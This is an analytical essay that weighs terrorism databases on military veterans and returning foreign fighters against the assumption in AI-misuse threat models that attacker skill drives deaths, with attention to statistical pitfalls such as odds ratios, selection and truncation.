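# Does an attacker's skill predict how many people die? Terrorism data and threat models of AI misuse

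## What "skill" and "lethality" mean, and how one could affect the other

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what now stops them. Many threat models of the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that some people would like to kill on a large scale but are held back largely by not knowing how, so more people will die if an AI system teaches them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers should report tests of chemical and biological capability, includes a sample threat model of this kind. Its hypothetical attackers have at most an undergraduate science degree and modest funds, and specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many of them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) relays a broader version from Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk. He argues that very few people are both able to make a biological weapon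 and eager to use one, and that AI could give the necessary skills to people who are eager but lack them.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers a scenario in which AI enables another 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. Righetti estimates that expected deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers would rise from about 2,000 a year to about 14,000, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000 around the higher figure.

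Nobody can check that estimate against past epidemics of this kind, because there have been none. Its underlying assumption, that knowledge makes attackers deadlier, is easier to check because past attackers differed greatly in knowledge and practice. Criminologists largely ignored terrorism before 2001, but they have since built databases of who the attackers were and how many people they killed. If the assumption is right, the pattern should appear in those records, though the results depend heavily on what a researcher counts as skill and what the deaths are divided by.

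### Stand-ins for skill

Skill, in what follows, means ability relevant to an attack. No database records it directly, so researchers use proxies.

Formal training is the easiest to find in the records. It covers what someone was taught, in an army or in an armed group's camp, and leaves open how much of it the person kept. START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, studied American extremists with a military past. According to START's *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders with U.S. Military Backgrounds* (2023), nearly half of those who plotted mass-casualty attacks after leaving the forces had been out for a decade or more. (A mass-casualty attack is one that kills or injures at least four people, unless a study sets another threshold.)

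Combat experience comes closer to practised ability, but it mixes ability with willingness to kill. Someone who has fought may shoot better, or may simply find it easier to kill. Researchers often count combat experience as part of "military background", a much looser category. START found evidence of combat experience for only about 27 per cent of the offenders with a military background.

Austin Doctor, Sam Hunter and Gina Ligon, writing for the British security research centre CREST, compared the leaders of armed groups. Groups whose leaders had seen combat killed more people in terrorist attacks, while groups whose leaders had formal military training killed fewer. The researchers had expected this because they thought training restrains leaders and combat teaches them to treat violence as a solution. If they are right, neither combat experience nor military training measures skill alone.

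Technical expertise, such as an engineer's or a chemist's, is closest to what an AI system might supply. Few attackers have it, so samples are small, and much of it is tacit knowledge, which is gained by practice and hard to pass on in writing. General education is often recorded, but it is the weakest proxy for skill. A degree suggests that its holder can read instructions and carry out a plan, but it also correlates with age, class and the job a group gives a recruit. AI threat models still rely on general education when they describe an attacker by academic degree.

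### From attempts to deaths

Lethality here means the number of people killed, and it needs a denominator. One can count deaths per plot, including plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned, or deaths per executed attack. A simple chain connects the two:

expected deaths = A × p × L

A is the number of attempts, or plots, in some period, p is the share of plots that become attacks, and L is the mean number of deaths per attack. The mean number of deaths per plot is therefore p × L.

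Risk analysts use similar formulas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the harm at the end. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies attack volume, probability of success and harm per success, and defines AI's contribution as the difference between the product with AI and without it. Its middle term is the probability that an attack succeeds, whereas p here requires only that the attack is executed. An attack that goes ahead but kills nobody therefore still counts as executed, and it lowers L.

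Some invented numbers show why the factors need separating.

| Case | Plots (A) | Share executed (p) | Executed attacks | Deaths per executed attack (L) | Deaths per plot | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| A doubles | 200 | 0.20 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 200 |
| p doubles | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | 5 | 2 | 200 |
| L doubles | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 200 |

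Each doubling adds the same number of deaths. A researcher who collects data only on executed attacks will notice only the doubling of L. If skill doubled p instead, that researcher would find five deaths per attack for both skilled and unskilled attackers, and might conclude that skill does not matter. Counting plots would reveal the effect on p, provided the database includes the failed ones, but it would still miss any effect on how many people try.

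The usual measure, deaths per executed attack, can make skilled attackers look less dangerous even when their skill leads to more deaths. Suppose skill doubles p because attackers carry out 20 plots that police would otherwise have stopped, and these extra attacks kill two people each. Total deaths rise from 100 to 140, but deaths per executed attack fall from 5 to 3.5.

AI threat models differ in which of the three factors they let AI change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) allows for all three, under the names "volume uplift" (more attacks), "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success) and "target uplift" (larger and better defended victims). In their main calculation for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attacks and, for some kinds, the chance of success, but hold harm per success fixed. Righetti similarly assumes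 that AI changes neither the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic nor the 2.5 million deaths if it does. The whole increase comes from more people being able to make the virus and more of them trying.

So these models don't depend on skilled attackers killing more people per attack. Finding that they don't would not change Righetti's estimate, but evidence that skill doesn't help people turn intentions into attacks would weaken it substantially.

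### Reading the statistics

Much of the evidence on plots comes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. START reported that extremists in its database who had served in the US military had 2.41 times the odds of being mass-casualty offenders compared with those who had not, with other recorded traits held equal.

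START's brief worded this as "2.41 times more likely", which overstates the difference because 2.41 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, but this outcome was common. Of the 451 people with military backgrounds, 37.7 per cent were mass-casualty offenders, which is odds of about 0.61. Dividing by 2.41 gives odds of about 0.25 for those without military backgrounds, or a probability of about 20 per cent. People who had served were therefore a little less than twice as likely to be mass-casualty offenders, though this conversion is rough because the 2.41 already adjusts for other traits.

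START's category also includes anyone who intended to kill or injure four or more people, whether or not the plot succeeded. The 2.41 therefore mainly reflects what people intended. Marine Corps Times (2023) nonetheless reported that training had made offenders "twice as deadly". START did find that plots involving people with military backgrounds killed four or more people nearly twice as often as other plots, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

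For death tolls, analysts usually turn to regression on counts, a family of models for whole numbers that cannot fall below zero. In its common form the model relates the logarithm of expected deaths to the attacker's traits:

log(expected deaths) = a + b × skill + other traits

Because of the logarithm, moving from unskilled (0) to skilled (1) multiplies expected deaths by e^b. A b of 0.69 means a doubling, a b of zero means no difference and a negative b means fewer deaths. The analyst can then compute predicted counts, which are the expected death tolls for two cases that differ only in skill.

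For example, in Doctor, Hunter and Ligon's work, as CREST presents it, the predicted number of terrorist attacks in a year more than doubled when an armed group's leader had combat experience, and predicted deaths more than tripled. Their raw averages, which compare leaders with and without any military experience, give a rough way to separate the number of attacks from the deaths per attack. Groups whose leaders had military experience carried out about 5.2 attacks a year against 3.3 for other groups, and killed about 29.7 people against 10.2. Both the number of attacks and the deaths per attack were therefore higher, with 5.7 deaths per attack against 3.1. However, these figures reflect the leaders' histories rather than the attackers'. Attack deaths also follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large events account for much of the total and can greatly change an average.

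A difference between groups may also be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who enters a group or dataset rather than from what their experience there did to them. People who enlist already differ from people who don't, at least in age and sex and perhaps in their interest in weapons. Armed groups may pick experienced fighters to lead the deadliest campaigns. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that selection can produce the same pattern as a real effect, and that random assignment, done properly, removes the problem. Researchers can randomly assign access to an AI system but not combat experience, so terrorism researchers adjust for the traits they have on record and hope that the unrecorded ones matter less.

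Databases are also subject to selection effects. The Trace, an American news outlet that covers gun violence, cautioned that START had looked only at people already in a set of dangerous extremists, so the 2.41 figure does not describe veterans at large. START also codes its cases from court records and news media. If journalists investigate an offender's military past mainly when many people have died, military service and deaths will be correlated in the data for that reason alone.

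A subtler problem affects datasets that include only attacks above some number of deaths. Suppose unskilled people carry out 100 attacks, of which 90 kill one person and 10 kill six, for a mean of 1.5 deaths. Skilled people also carry out 100, of which 70 kill one and 30 kill six, for a mean of 2.5. In a dataset limited to attacks with at least four deaths, both groups average six, so skill appears to have no effect. Skill can even appear to reduce deaths. If it turns attacks that would have killed two people into attacks that kill four, those attacks enter the dataset and lower the skilled group's average. Statisticians call this kind of cutoff truncation, and a larger sample does not remove the bias it causes.

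### Uplift and the binding constraint

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other resources available. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure it against what conventional tools already allow, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measures it against publicly available research and tools. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that some organisations apply the word to any gain in human performance, others only to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another.

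Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, U, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If a person could do nothing unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. When unaided performance is low, a large U can reflect a small absolute gain. Raising the success rate from 1 to 5 per cent gives a U of 5, while raising it from 40 to 80 per cent gives a U of only 2 but adds ten times as many successes.

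Uplift is a change in skill on a task. It may or may not raise A, p or L, and the effect may depend on who receives it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices (people without specialist training in the field), because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The review also distinguishes access to information from operational skill.

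The term "binding constraint" has a history in development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that poor countries should look for the obstacle whose removal would most increase growth, instead of working through long lists of reforms. The biggest obstacle is not necessarily the binding one. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may achieve almost nothing if firms don't want to invest. For attacks, the binding constraint is the factor that would increase the harm if it were relaxed, when relaxing the others would not. Even if would-be attackers know very little, their lack of knowledge may not be what stops them.

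How much this matters depends on how the factors combine. An imaginary plot might score 2 out of ten for skill, 6 for materials and 3 for resolve. If the factors multiply, the result is 36, and each doubling of skill doubles it. If the lowest factor sets the result, the plot starts at 2. Doubling skill to 4 raises the result only to 3, because resolve is now the lowest factor, and doubling skill again has no effect.

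Real threat models fall between these. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages an attacker must pass, so the overall chance of success can't exceed that of the least likely stage. Even a very large gain in the stages that depend on information may therefore leave overall success unlikely while physical barriers or the need for tacit knowledge limit the other stages. They add that automation is eroding those other barriers, and that alternative routes weaken any bottleneck. If either of two independent routes is enough, and each works 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. The experts Righetti interviewed also doubted that any single step blocks every attempt. They thought that removing one layer of defence adds less risk when the other layers are strong, and that removing several has a multiplied effect.

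What we can learn from past attacks depends on which of these models is right. If the factors multiply, skill should raise the death toll in every attack, including those that require little of it, but if the scarcest factor sets the limit, skill will make a difference only where it was lacking. In that case, a finding that trained gunmen kill no more people than untrained ones would be very little evidence about weapons that few people can make. A finding that former soldiers carry out more of their plots would not show whether the other plotters lacked knowledge, nerve or reliable friends.

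## Military service and mass-casualty plots in the United States

The odds ratio of 2.41 comes from a brief that START published in June 2023. The brief uses START's PIRUS database (Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States), which covers more than 3,000 people who committed ideologically motivated crimes. In 2021, START's researchers began searching specifically for offenders who had served in the US military. For the brief, they analyzed people who committed crimes from 1990 to 2022, excluding those charged over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. They ran a regression to find which traits distinguished mass-casualty offenders from all other extremists, including non-violent ones.

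A military background had the largest odds ratio. Mental health concerns came next at 1.50, followed by membership of an isolated clique (1.43), acting alone (1.34) and an earlier criminal record (1.26). Advanced education, another possible proxy for skill, made no significant difference. The database includes 170 people with military backgrounds who took part in 144 mass-casualty plots. They made up about a quarter of its mass-casualty offenders, whereas 8 per cent of American adults had served in the military, according to START.

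Michael Jensen, who led the research, told the Associated Press in 2024 that when people with military backgrounds radicalise, "they tend to radicalize to the point of mass violence", which is a claim about intent. He also said that his main concern was somebody using skills the military had taught them "to be extremely lethal". If he is right about skill, plots involving former soldiers should turn out differently from other plots. A difference in intent would show up earlier, in who plans a mass-casualty attack at all.

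### How START coded ambition

When a plot hurt fewer than four people, START's researchers judged the offenders' intent from their statements and their combination of targets and weapons. On that basis, they classified 115 of the 144 plots involving someone with a military background, or four-fifths, as mass-casualty plots, although most of the 115 hurt nobody.

Using weapons as evidence of intent can also inflate the odds ratio. The Associated Press analysed START's data and found that plots, whether or not they were carried out, more often included firearms or weapons training when they involved people with military backgrounds. Suppose a former soldier and a civilian make equally vague threats, but the former soldier owns more guns. A researcher could reasonably count only the former soldier as planning mass casualties, even though neither person was more ambitious or more capable.

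The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. START's companion brief, *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders* (March 2023), reported military experience for 21.1 per cent of mass-casualty offenders, 15.6 per cent of other violent offenders and 14 per cent of non-violent ones. Those shares imply odds ratios of about 1.4 against other violent offenders and 1.6 against non-violent ones. Both are well below 2.41, though the March figures stop a year earlier and are not adjusted for other traits.

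START has since updated the data but has not recalculated the odds ratio. In *Radicalization in the Ranks*, Jensen, Kane and colleagues (2024) counted 730 extremist offenders with military backgrounds up to 2023, this time including people charged over the Capitol attack. Excluding the Capitol defendants, about 57 per cent of those with military backgrounds had plotted or committed violence, compared with 57.8 per cent of extremists who had never served. Extremists with military backgrounds were therefore no more likely to be violent than the others in the database, but those who were violent more often planned mass-casualty attacks.

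Skill might still be part of the reason, since people who have handled weapons may expect to succeed and so plan bigger attacks. *Plot details in extremist activity based on prior military experience* (2025), another analysis of PIRUS, found that civilians, veterans and serving personnel differed in how many deaths their plots were expected to cause, and that veterans were more likely to be leaders. A veteran could make a plot more dangerous by organising other people, even if the others shoot just as well.

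### What became of the plots

START's June brief also compared outcomes, but it gave only percentages for plots without a military participant. A total of about 330 plots fits those percentages, so the counts in the right-hand column below are reconstructed from that total and the percentages.

| Outcome | Someone with a military background | Nobody with a military background |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or foiled, nobody hurt | 106 (73.6%) | 262 (79.4%) |
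| One to three people killed or injured | 9 (6.3%) | 24 (7.3%) |
| Four or more killed or injured, fewer than four killed | 16 (11.1%) | 27 (8.2%) |
| Four or more killed | 13 (9.0%) | 17 (5.2%) |
| All mass-casualty plots | 144 | about 330 |

Plots in the military group were 1.75 times as likely to kill four or more people as plots in the other group. That ratio is the product of two smaller ones. Plots in the military group were more likely to hurt at least one person, at 26.4 per cent against 20.6 per cent, a ratio of 1.28. Among the plots that did hurt someone, 13 of 38 in the military group (34 per cent) killed four or more people, compared with 17 of 68 in the other group (25 per cent), a ratio of 1.37.

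At the civilian rate of 25 per cent, nine or ten of the military group's 38 harmful plots would have killed four or more people, three or four fewer than actually did. If the groups did not really differ, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten. Of all plots, 9.0 per cent in the military group and 5.2 per cent in the civilian group killed four or more people, a gap that chance alone would match or exceed about one time in nine. The evidence is somewhat stronger for plots that killed or injured four or more people, at 20.1 per cent against 13.3 per cent, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about one time in seventeen. START published no significance tests for any of these outcomes.

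Looking only at harmful plots could also understate the effect of skill, for the same reason that counting deaths per executed attack can.

The June brief cannot be used to calculate p, the share of plots that become attacks, because its first row combines foiled plots with attacks that hurt nobody. The March brief separates the two for the database as a whole. Of 439 mass-casualty plots, police foiled 295 before any harm to people or property. Another 43 became attacks in which the attackers used weapons or damaged property but hurt nobody.

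*Radicalization in the Ranks* comes closer to measuring p. It covers 287 premeditated plots by people with military backgrounds to kill or injure at least one person, and it counts 32.8 per cent of them as successful, slightly below the 35.3 per cent for extremists without military backgrounds. "Successful" seems to mean that the attack went ahead, since 32.8 per cent is 94 plots and at most 79 hurt anyone. Jensen and colleagues concluded that military skills "did not translate into unusually high attack success rates", which is in tension with Jensen's remark to the Associated Press two months earlier.

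Law enforcement stopped 63.8 per cent of the 287 plots, while the plotters' own errors ended only 3.4 per cent. Some of the plots that police stopped would presumably have failed anyway. Still, whether an attack went ahead usually depended on whether the police found out in time, and ordinary military training has little effect on that.

Both sets of results can be right. The later report includes plots against a single person, and former soldiers may more often choose well-protected targets, which would lower their success rate however skilled they were. But it is hard to see how military training could give plotters a large advantage in carrying out attacks if their success rate is slightly lower. The June brief counted 29 attacks by people with military backgrounds that killed or injured four or more people. The later report counts 26, perhaps because it covers only premeditated plots.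 That difference is about as large as the gap of three or four attacks between the groups in the June figures.

Plots involving people with military backgrounds killed 314 people between 1990 and 2022, 168 of them in a single attack in 1995. START's publications give no death total for other plots over the same period, so they cannot be used to compare L, the mean number of deaths per executed attack, between the two groups.

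### Does more military experience make a difference?

If military skill explains the 2.41 figure, people with more military experience should be more likely to be mass-casualty offenders. Epidemiologists call this a dose-response relationship, and they look for it when they cannot run an experiment. START's June brief allows a rough check because it compares the 170 mass-casualty offenders with the other 281 offenders who had military backgrounds.

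Mass-casualty offenders were about as likely as the other offenders to have deployed to a combat zone (39 per cent against 38.8) and to have evidence of combat experience (26.6 per cent against 27.2). Rates of post-traumatic stress disorder linked to military service were also nearly the same in both groups.

The clearer differences were in the offenders' personal lives. Mass-casualty offenders were less likely than other offenders to be married (25.3 per cent against 38.6) and more likely to be unemployed (26 against 17.5) or have a record of mental illness (40.4 against 29.3). They were also much more likely to belong to an isolated clique (35 against 13.3).

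START singled out one difference related to military service. Of the mass-casualty offenders who had left the forces, 32.1 per cent had received an administrative or punitive discharge, compared with 25.6 per cent of the others. The brief does not mark this gap as statistically significant, and chance could easily explain it in groups of this size. Even if the gap is real, it would suggest that the mass-casualty offenders were less skilled, since a bad discharge means that someone's service went wrong and may mean that it ended early.

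This check relies on public sources, which often leave out deployments and combat, and Jensen and colleagues describe their figures on both as conservative. If the researchers missed many combat veterans in both groups, a real difference would look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the press covers the worst plots more closely, which should make combat experience look more common among mass-casualty offenders, but it does not look more common among them. START does not report how many people combat veterans killed compared with other former soldiers, so the check shows only who plotted mass-casualty attacks. It also covers only service in the US forces, which leaves out most people who learned to fight with armed groups abroad.

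The best defense of the skill explanation is that recruits may learn everything that helps in an attack on civilians during their first few months of training. Years of service and combat would then add nothing, but former soldiers would still have an advantage over people who never served. Comparing the two groups cannot show the effect of basic training because nearly everyone in both had it.

START's figures do not rule this out, but they make it less plausible. Only 18 per cent of those who plotted mass-casualty attacks after leaving the military did so within two years. Nearly half had been out for a decade or more, so any military skills they still had must have lasted that long or been kept up through civilian practice, which is open to people who never served. *Plot details in extremist activity based on prior military experience* likewise notes that people can acquire comparable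 skills outside the military and that the assumed advantage "remains largely untested". START's category also includes people who left before completing basic training, who were 35 of the 730 in the later data.

Selection is another possible explanation. In a commentary on how START's results fit with its own survey, the research institute RAND (2023) noted that extremist groups make a particular effort to recruit veterans. A former leader of the neo-Nazi National Socialist Movement told RAND that the group had recruited around military bases. Groups may also pick their veterans for violent operations. If they do, veterans will turn up in the most ambitious plots even if they perform no better than others would have. RAND adds that a habit of planning and commitment to a mission might make veterans more likely to act, which would be an effect of military service but not of weapons skill.

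About 55 per cent of the plots in *Radicalization in the Ranks* involved two or more offenders, often a mix of people who had served and people who had not. It is hard to attribute the outcome of such a plot to one member's training.

START's regression may also not have accounted for some differences between the groups. The listed traits do not include sex or ideology. Women make up 2.5 per cent of the extremists with military backgrounds and 12.4 per cent of the rest, but this difference could explain only a little of the 2.41, because women are a small minority in both groups. The effect of leaving out ideology is harder to guess.

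### Extremist beliefs among veterans

START compared extremists only with one another, so surveys are a better guide to what veterans in general believe. Helmus, Brown and Ramchand surveyed a representative sample of nearly 1,000 American veterans for RAND's *Prevalence of Veteran Support for Extremist Groups and Extremist Beliefs* (2023). Of these veterans, 17.7 per cent supported political violence, close to the 19 per cent in an earlier survey of the general public. About 29 per cent believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing native-born people with immigrants, compared with 34 per cent of the public. Veterans were generally less likely than the public to support extremist groups.

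A larger survey also found few differences. Tomsich and Wintemute (2025), in *Militancy in the military*, analysed answers from 12,947 adults, including 2,255 with military backgrounds. After adjusting for age, sex, politics and other traits, they found that people who had served were 5 percentage points more likely to say they were very or completely willing to use force on their own for a political objective, and 2.8 points more likely to say they would organise others to do so. But they were no more willing to injure or kill anyone, and those who had served in a combat zone did not differ from other military respondents on any question.

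Survey results conflict. Tomsich and Wintemute cite work by Pape and colleagues, who found veterans nearly twice as likely as other people to endorse using force to return Donald Trump to the presidency. Age may explain much of the difference. That sample excluded people over 65, who made up half of the veterans in RAND's survey, and RAND notes that support for extremist groups tends to be higher among the young. An average across all veterans could therefore hide higher support among younger ones.

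People may also misreport their views. When RAND interviewed some of its respondents in 2023, almost all of those who had reported supporting the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in the survey a year earlier denied it, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2024). A survey of a few thousand people is also too small to reveal much about the very few who go on to plan an attack.

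The evidence from actual offenders is less settled. A 2023 review for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, quoted by The Intercept (2024), found no evidence of disproportionate numbers of violent extremists in the military. Jensen and colleagues, who counted veterans as well as serving personnel, reported that people with military backgrounds were 14.7 per cent of criminal extremists, about double their share of the adult population. But most extremist offenders are white men, and Tomsich and Wintemute note that 14 per cent of white men in the United States are veterans. Compared with that figure, people who have served are hardly over-represented among extremist offenders in general. Their share of mass-casualty offenders, about 25 per cent, is still high, but it is less than twice the veteran share of white men, whereas START compared it with the share of all adults and found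 it more than three times as high.

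## Foreign fighters and the effect of combat experience on plots

Few extremists who served in the US forces are known to have seen combat, so they are a weak test of the effect of combat experience. People who left Western countries to join armed groups in places such as Afghanistan, Chechnya or Syria are a better test. Some of them came home and plotted attacks, and researchers can compare their plots with those of people who never left. The veteran effect is the claim that plots are more likely to be carried out, and to kill people, when they include someone who has fought abroad.

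### Hegghammer's estimate

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Hegghammer's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013). He assembled a dataset of 106 jihadist (violent Islamist) plots in Europe, North America and Australia between 1990 and 2010, including those that police foiled. Of the 401 people involved, at least 107 had previously been foreign fighters. Hegghammer used that term for anyone who had fought or trained with an armed group outside the West, so his "veterans" include people who attended a training camp but never saw combat.

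At least one veteran took part in 49 of the plots. Fourteen of those 49 became attacks (28.6 per cent) and eight killed someone (16.3 per cent). Of the 57 plots without a veteran, ten became attacks (17.5 per cent) and four killed someone (7 per cent). Hegghammer concluded that having a veteran made a plot about 1.5 times as likely to be carried out and twice as likely to kill. His counts give slightly larger ratios, 1.63 and 2.33.

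The second ratio (2.33) includes the first (1.63), because a plot has to be executed before it can kill anyone. Among executed plots, 8 of 14 with a veteran killed someone (57 per cent), compared with 4 of 10 without (40 per cent), a ratio of 1.43. Multiplying 1.63 by 1.43 gives 2.33, so a little more than half of the apparent effect comes from whether plots were executed. The rest comes from whether an executed attack killed anyone, not how many it killed, so none of these ratios measures L, the mean number of deaths per executed attack.

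These numbers are too small to establish much, as Fisher's exact test shows. The test keeps the totals fixed, at 49 plots with a veteran and 12 fatal plots. If the 12 fatal plots fell at random among the 106, five or six would include a veteran on average. Eight did, and chance alone would produce a split at least that unusual about 22 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure is 24 per cent for whether a plot was executed and 68 per cent for whether an executed plot killed anyone. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. To meet that threshold, at least ten of the 12 fatal plots would have had to involve a veteran.

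These results don't rule out an effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval around the 2.33 runs from about 0.75 to 7.3, so the data are consistent with veterans making deaths anywhere from slightly less likely to about seven times as likely. Even if veterans doubled the chance that a plot kills, a dataset of this size would usually not produce a statistically significant result.

Hegghammer's data may also be biased. He searched press reports and other public sources for the plotters' pasts, and he thinks he missed some foreign experience, especially in poorly documented European plots. If reporters again looked hardest at the pasts of people who had killed, most of the missed veterans would belong to foiled plots. Those plots would be counted as having no veterans, which would make veterans look more successful than they were.

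American sting operations may have pushed the figures the same way. Hegghammer cites John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who judged that the authorities had essentially created or greatly facilitated 24 of the 50 US cases they studied. A plot controlled by an informant has almost no chance of becoming an attack. If few such plots included a veteran, they lowered the execution rate of plots without veterans for reasons unrelated to skill. Larger cells are also more likely to include a veteran because they have more members, and they may kill more people because more attackers take part.

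Hegghammer pointed to other studies with similar results, but they add only limited support. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman examined 60 plots by 46 networks between 1993 and 2008, and also found that having a veteran involved doubled the chance that a plot was carried out. But Sageman's period falls within Hegghammer's, so many of the plots are probably the same. Paul Cruickshank found a veteran in 12 of the 21 most serious plots from 2004 to 2010, or 57 per cent. That is not far above the 46 per cent for all of Hegghammer's plots, and it cannot show whether the veterans made those plots serious.

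Even a firmly established veteran effect might not be due to skill. Hegghammer estimates that only about one in nine foreign fighters came back to attack the West. Among the 107 who did, he found two who said they had gone abroad to train for such an attack and 45 who had gone to join an insurgency. Some changed their minds in a camp, after leaders planning attacks in the West asked them to take part. A group that chooses attackers from its recruits will probably choose the capable and committed ones, and it may also give them money, helpers and orders. Their plots could do better for these reasons even if the camp taught them nothing useful.

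### The plots after 2010

Leduc (2016), in *Are returning foreign fighters dangerous?*, repeated the comparison after adding Hegghammer's data on plots from January 2011 to June 2015. The difference in execution disappeared in the larger dataset of 175 plots. The middle row of this table, which is Leduc's totals minus the original counts, shows why.

| Period | Executed, with a veteran | Executed, without a veteran | Ratio of the two rates |
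|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2010 | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 10 of 57 (17.5%) | 1.63 |
| 2011 to mid-2015 | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 14 of 42 (33.3%) | 0.44 |
| Whole period | 18 of 76 (23.7%) | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | 0.98 |

After 2010 the pattern reversed. The execution rate halved for plots with a veteran and nearly doubled for the others. Chance would produce a gap like the one after 2010 about one time in ten, so neither period is convincing alone. The change between periods is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a change like it about one time in thirty, according to a rough test.

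The result may still reflect how the data were compiled. The subtraction assumes that Leduc kept Hegghammer's coding of the first 106 plots and that both datasets define plots and veterans the same way. Leduc had the number of foreign fighters for only 167 plots but sorted all 175 into one group or the other. The smallest cell contains only four executed plots, so a few coding decisions could change the result considerably.

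Leduc also used a regression to predict whether a plot would be executed, adjusting for country and year. Leduc describes the result as a 14 per cent increase in the probability of execution when a veteran took part. However, the coefficient in the table is −0.42, which means the odds of execution were roughly a third lower with a veteran (e^−0.42 ≈ 0.66). The estimate is far from statistically significant.

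Leduc also tested casualties per plot, counting both deaths and injuries and scoring foiled plots as zero. This regression used the share of a cell's members who were veterans and controlled for cell size, to address the concern about large cells. Across all 175 plots, a cell made up entirely of veterans was associated with about 115 more casualties than a cell with none. Leduc then removed the three attacks that had each caused more than a thousand casualties, which is a debatable choice, and the association disappeared. All-veteran cells now had three fewer casualties, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the correlation between the number of veterans in a cell and its casualties fell from 0.70 to −0.02.

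Leduc's data do not support the study's conclusions that veterans do not make execution more likely and that returnees are no more of a threat than "any other member of the population". The 95 per cent interval around the overall ratio of 0.98 runs from about 0.57 to 1.67, which just includes Hegghammer's 1.63. The study also compares only people who had already joined a plot, so it cannot show how likely a returnee is to start one. If Hegghammer's one in nine is even roughly right, returnees are far more likely to do so than the average citizen.

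### Returnees in the United States

American data point more clearly against a veteran effect. *How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?* separated the US plots from the rest of Hegghammer's dataset. Plots that included an American returnee were less likely to be completed, and those that became attacks were less likely to cause mass casualties. *Sometimes they come back* found the same two things in data from 1990 to 2017. The two studies overlap so heavily that they are little more than one piece of evidence, and both overlap with Hegghammer and Leduc. If the American pattern already held before 2010, the positive effect in Hegghammer's non-US plots must have been larger than his overall average.

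LaFree's *Terrorist Displacement* compares people instead of plots, using an addition to START's PIRUS database that records the travel and plotting of 468 Islamist extremists in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Only 57 had returned from a foreign conflict. LaFree describes them as a moderate threat, but found that extremists who never travelled, or who tried and failed, were more likely to carry out successful attacks. Those who wanted to fight abroad but were stopped had the highest rate of involvement in plots. LaFree calls this displacement, and it means that travel bans can increase A, the number of attempts, among people who gained no experience abroad.

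These results don't prove that fighting abroad teaches nothing. Hegghammer notes that the United States appears to have prosecuted foreign fighting more aggressively than European countries, and a returnee in prison cannot carry out an attack, however much he learned. *How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?* also warns that America's location and long record of prosecutions may make it different from other Western countries.

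American returnees may also have had less help. START cites captured documents suggesting that Islamic State preferred to send Europeans home to attack, because they could return more easily and there were many more of them. If so, American returnees more often had to rely on whatever skills they had learned in the camps, without an organisation's support. Their plots did worse than those of people who had never left. That fits the idea that organisation, more than individual skill, accounted for the success of some European plots, though policing and geography also differed.

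### Gaining skill and being detected

Both US studies suggest that someone who fights abroad may learn useful skills but may also become known to the authorities, which makes a plot he joins easier to discover. According to *Jihadist Attacks in the West* (Vidino and Marone, 2022), plots with several members and frequent contact with jihadists in other countries run a greater risk of detection. Some al-Qaeda ideologues discouraged Western recruits from training abroad, partly because travel was risky.

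If experience abroad multiplies the share of plots executed (p) by d and the deaths per executed attack (L) by g, it multiplies deaths per plot (p × L) by d × g. In Leduc's later plots, d was about 0.44, so veterans would have had to kill more than 2.25 times as many people per attack to match everyone else's deaths per plot. Up to 2010, d was 1.63, so veterans didn't need to kill more people per attack to match them.

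Data from Europe suggest that exposure mattered even in that earlier period. Jordan (2012), in *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010*, sorted 85 incidents by whether the plotters had links to a jihadist organisation. Police disrupted 83 per cent of the 41 plots by linked cells, 79 per cent of the 29 by independent cells and 40 per cent of the 15 by individuals acting alone. The rest roughly fit the definition of executed plots used for p, although Jordan classes most of them as "failed" because the attackers did not achieve what they intended.

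Linked cells got as far as an attack less than a third as often as lone attackers, but they caused nearly all the deaths. They killed 243 people, about six per plot, while independent cells killed one. Jordan's casualty figures for completed attacks include no deaths caused by lone attackers. Jordan attributes lone attackers' poor results to a lack of professionalism and expert support.

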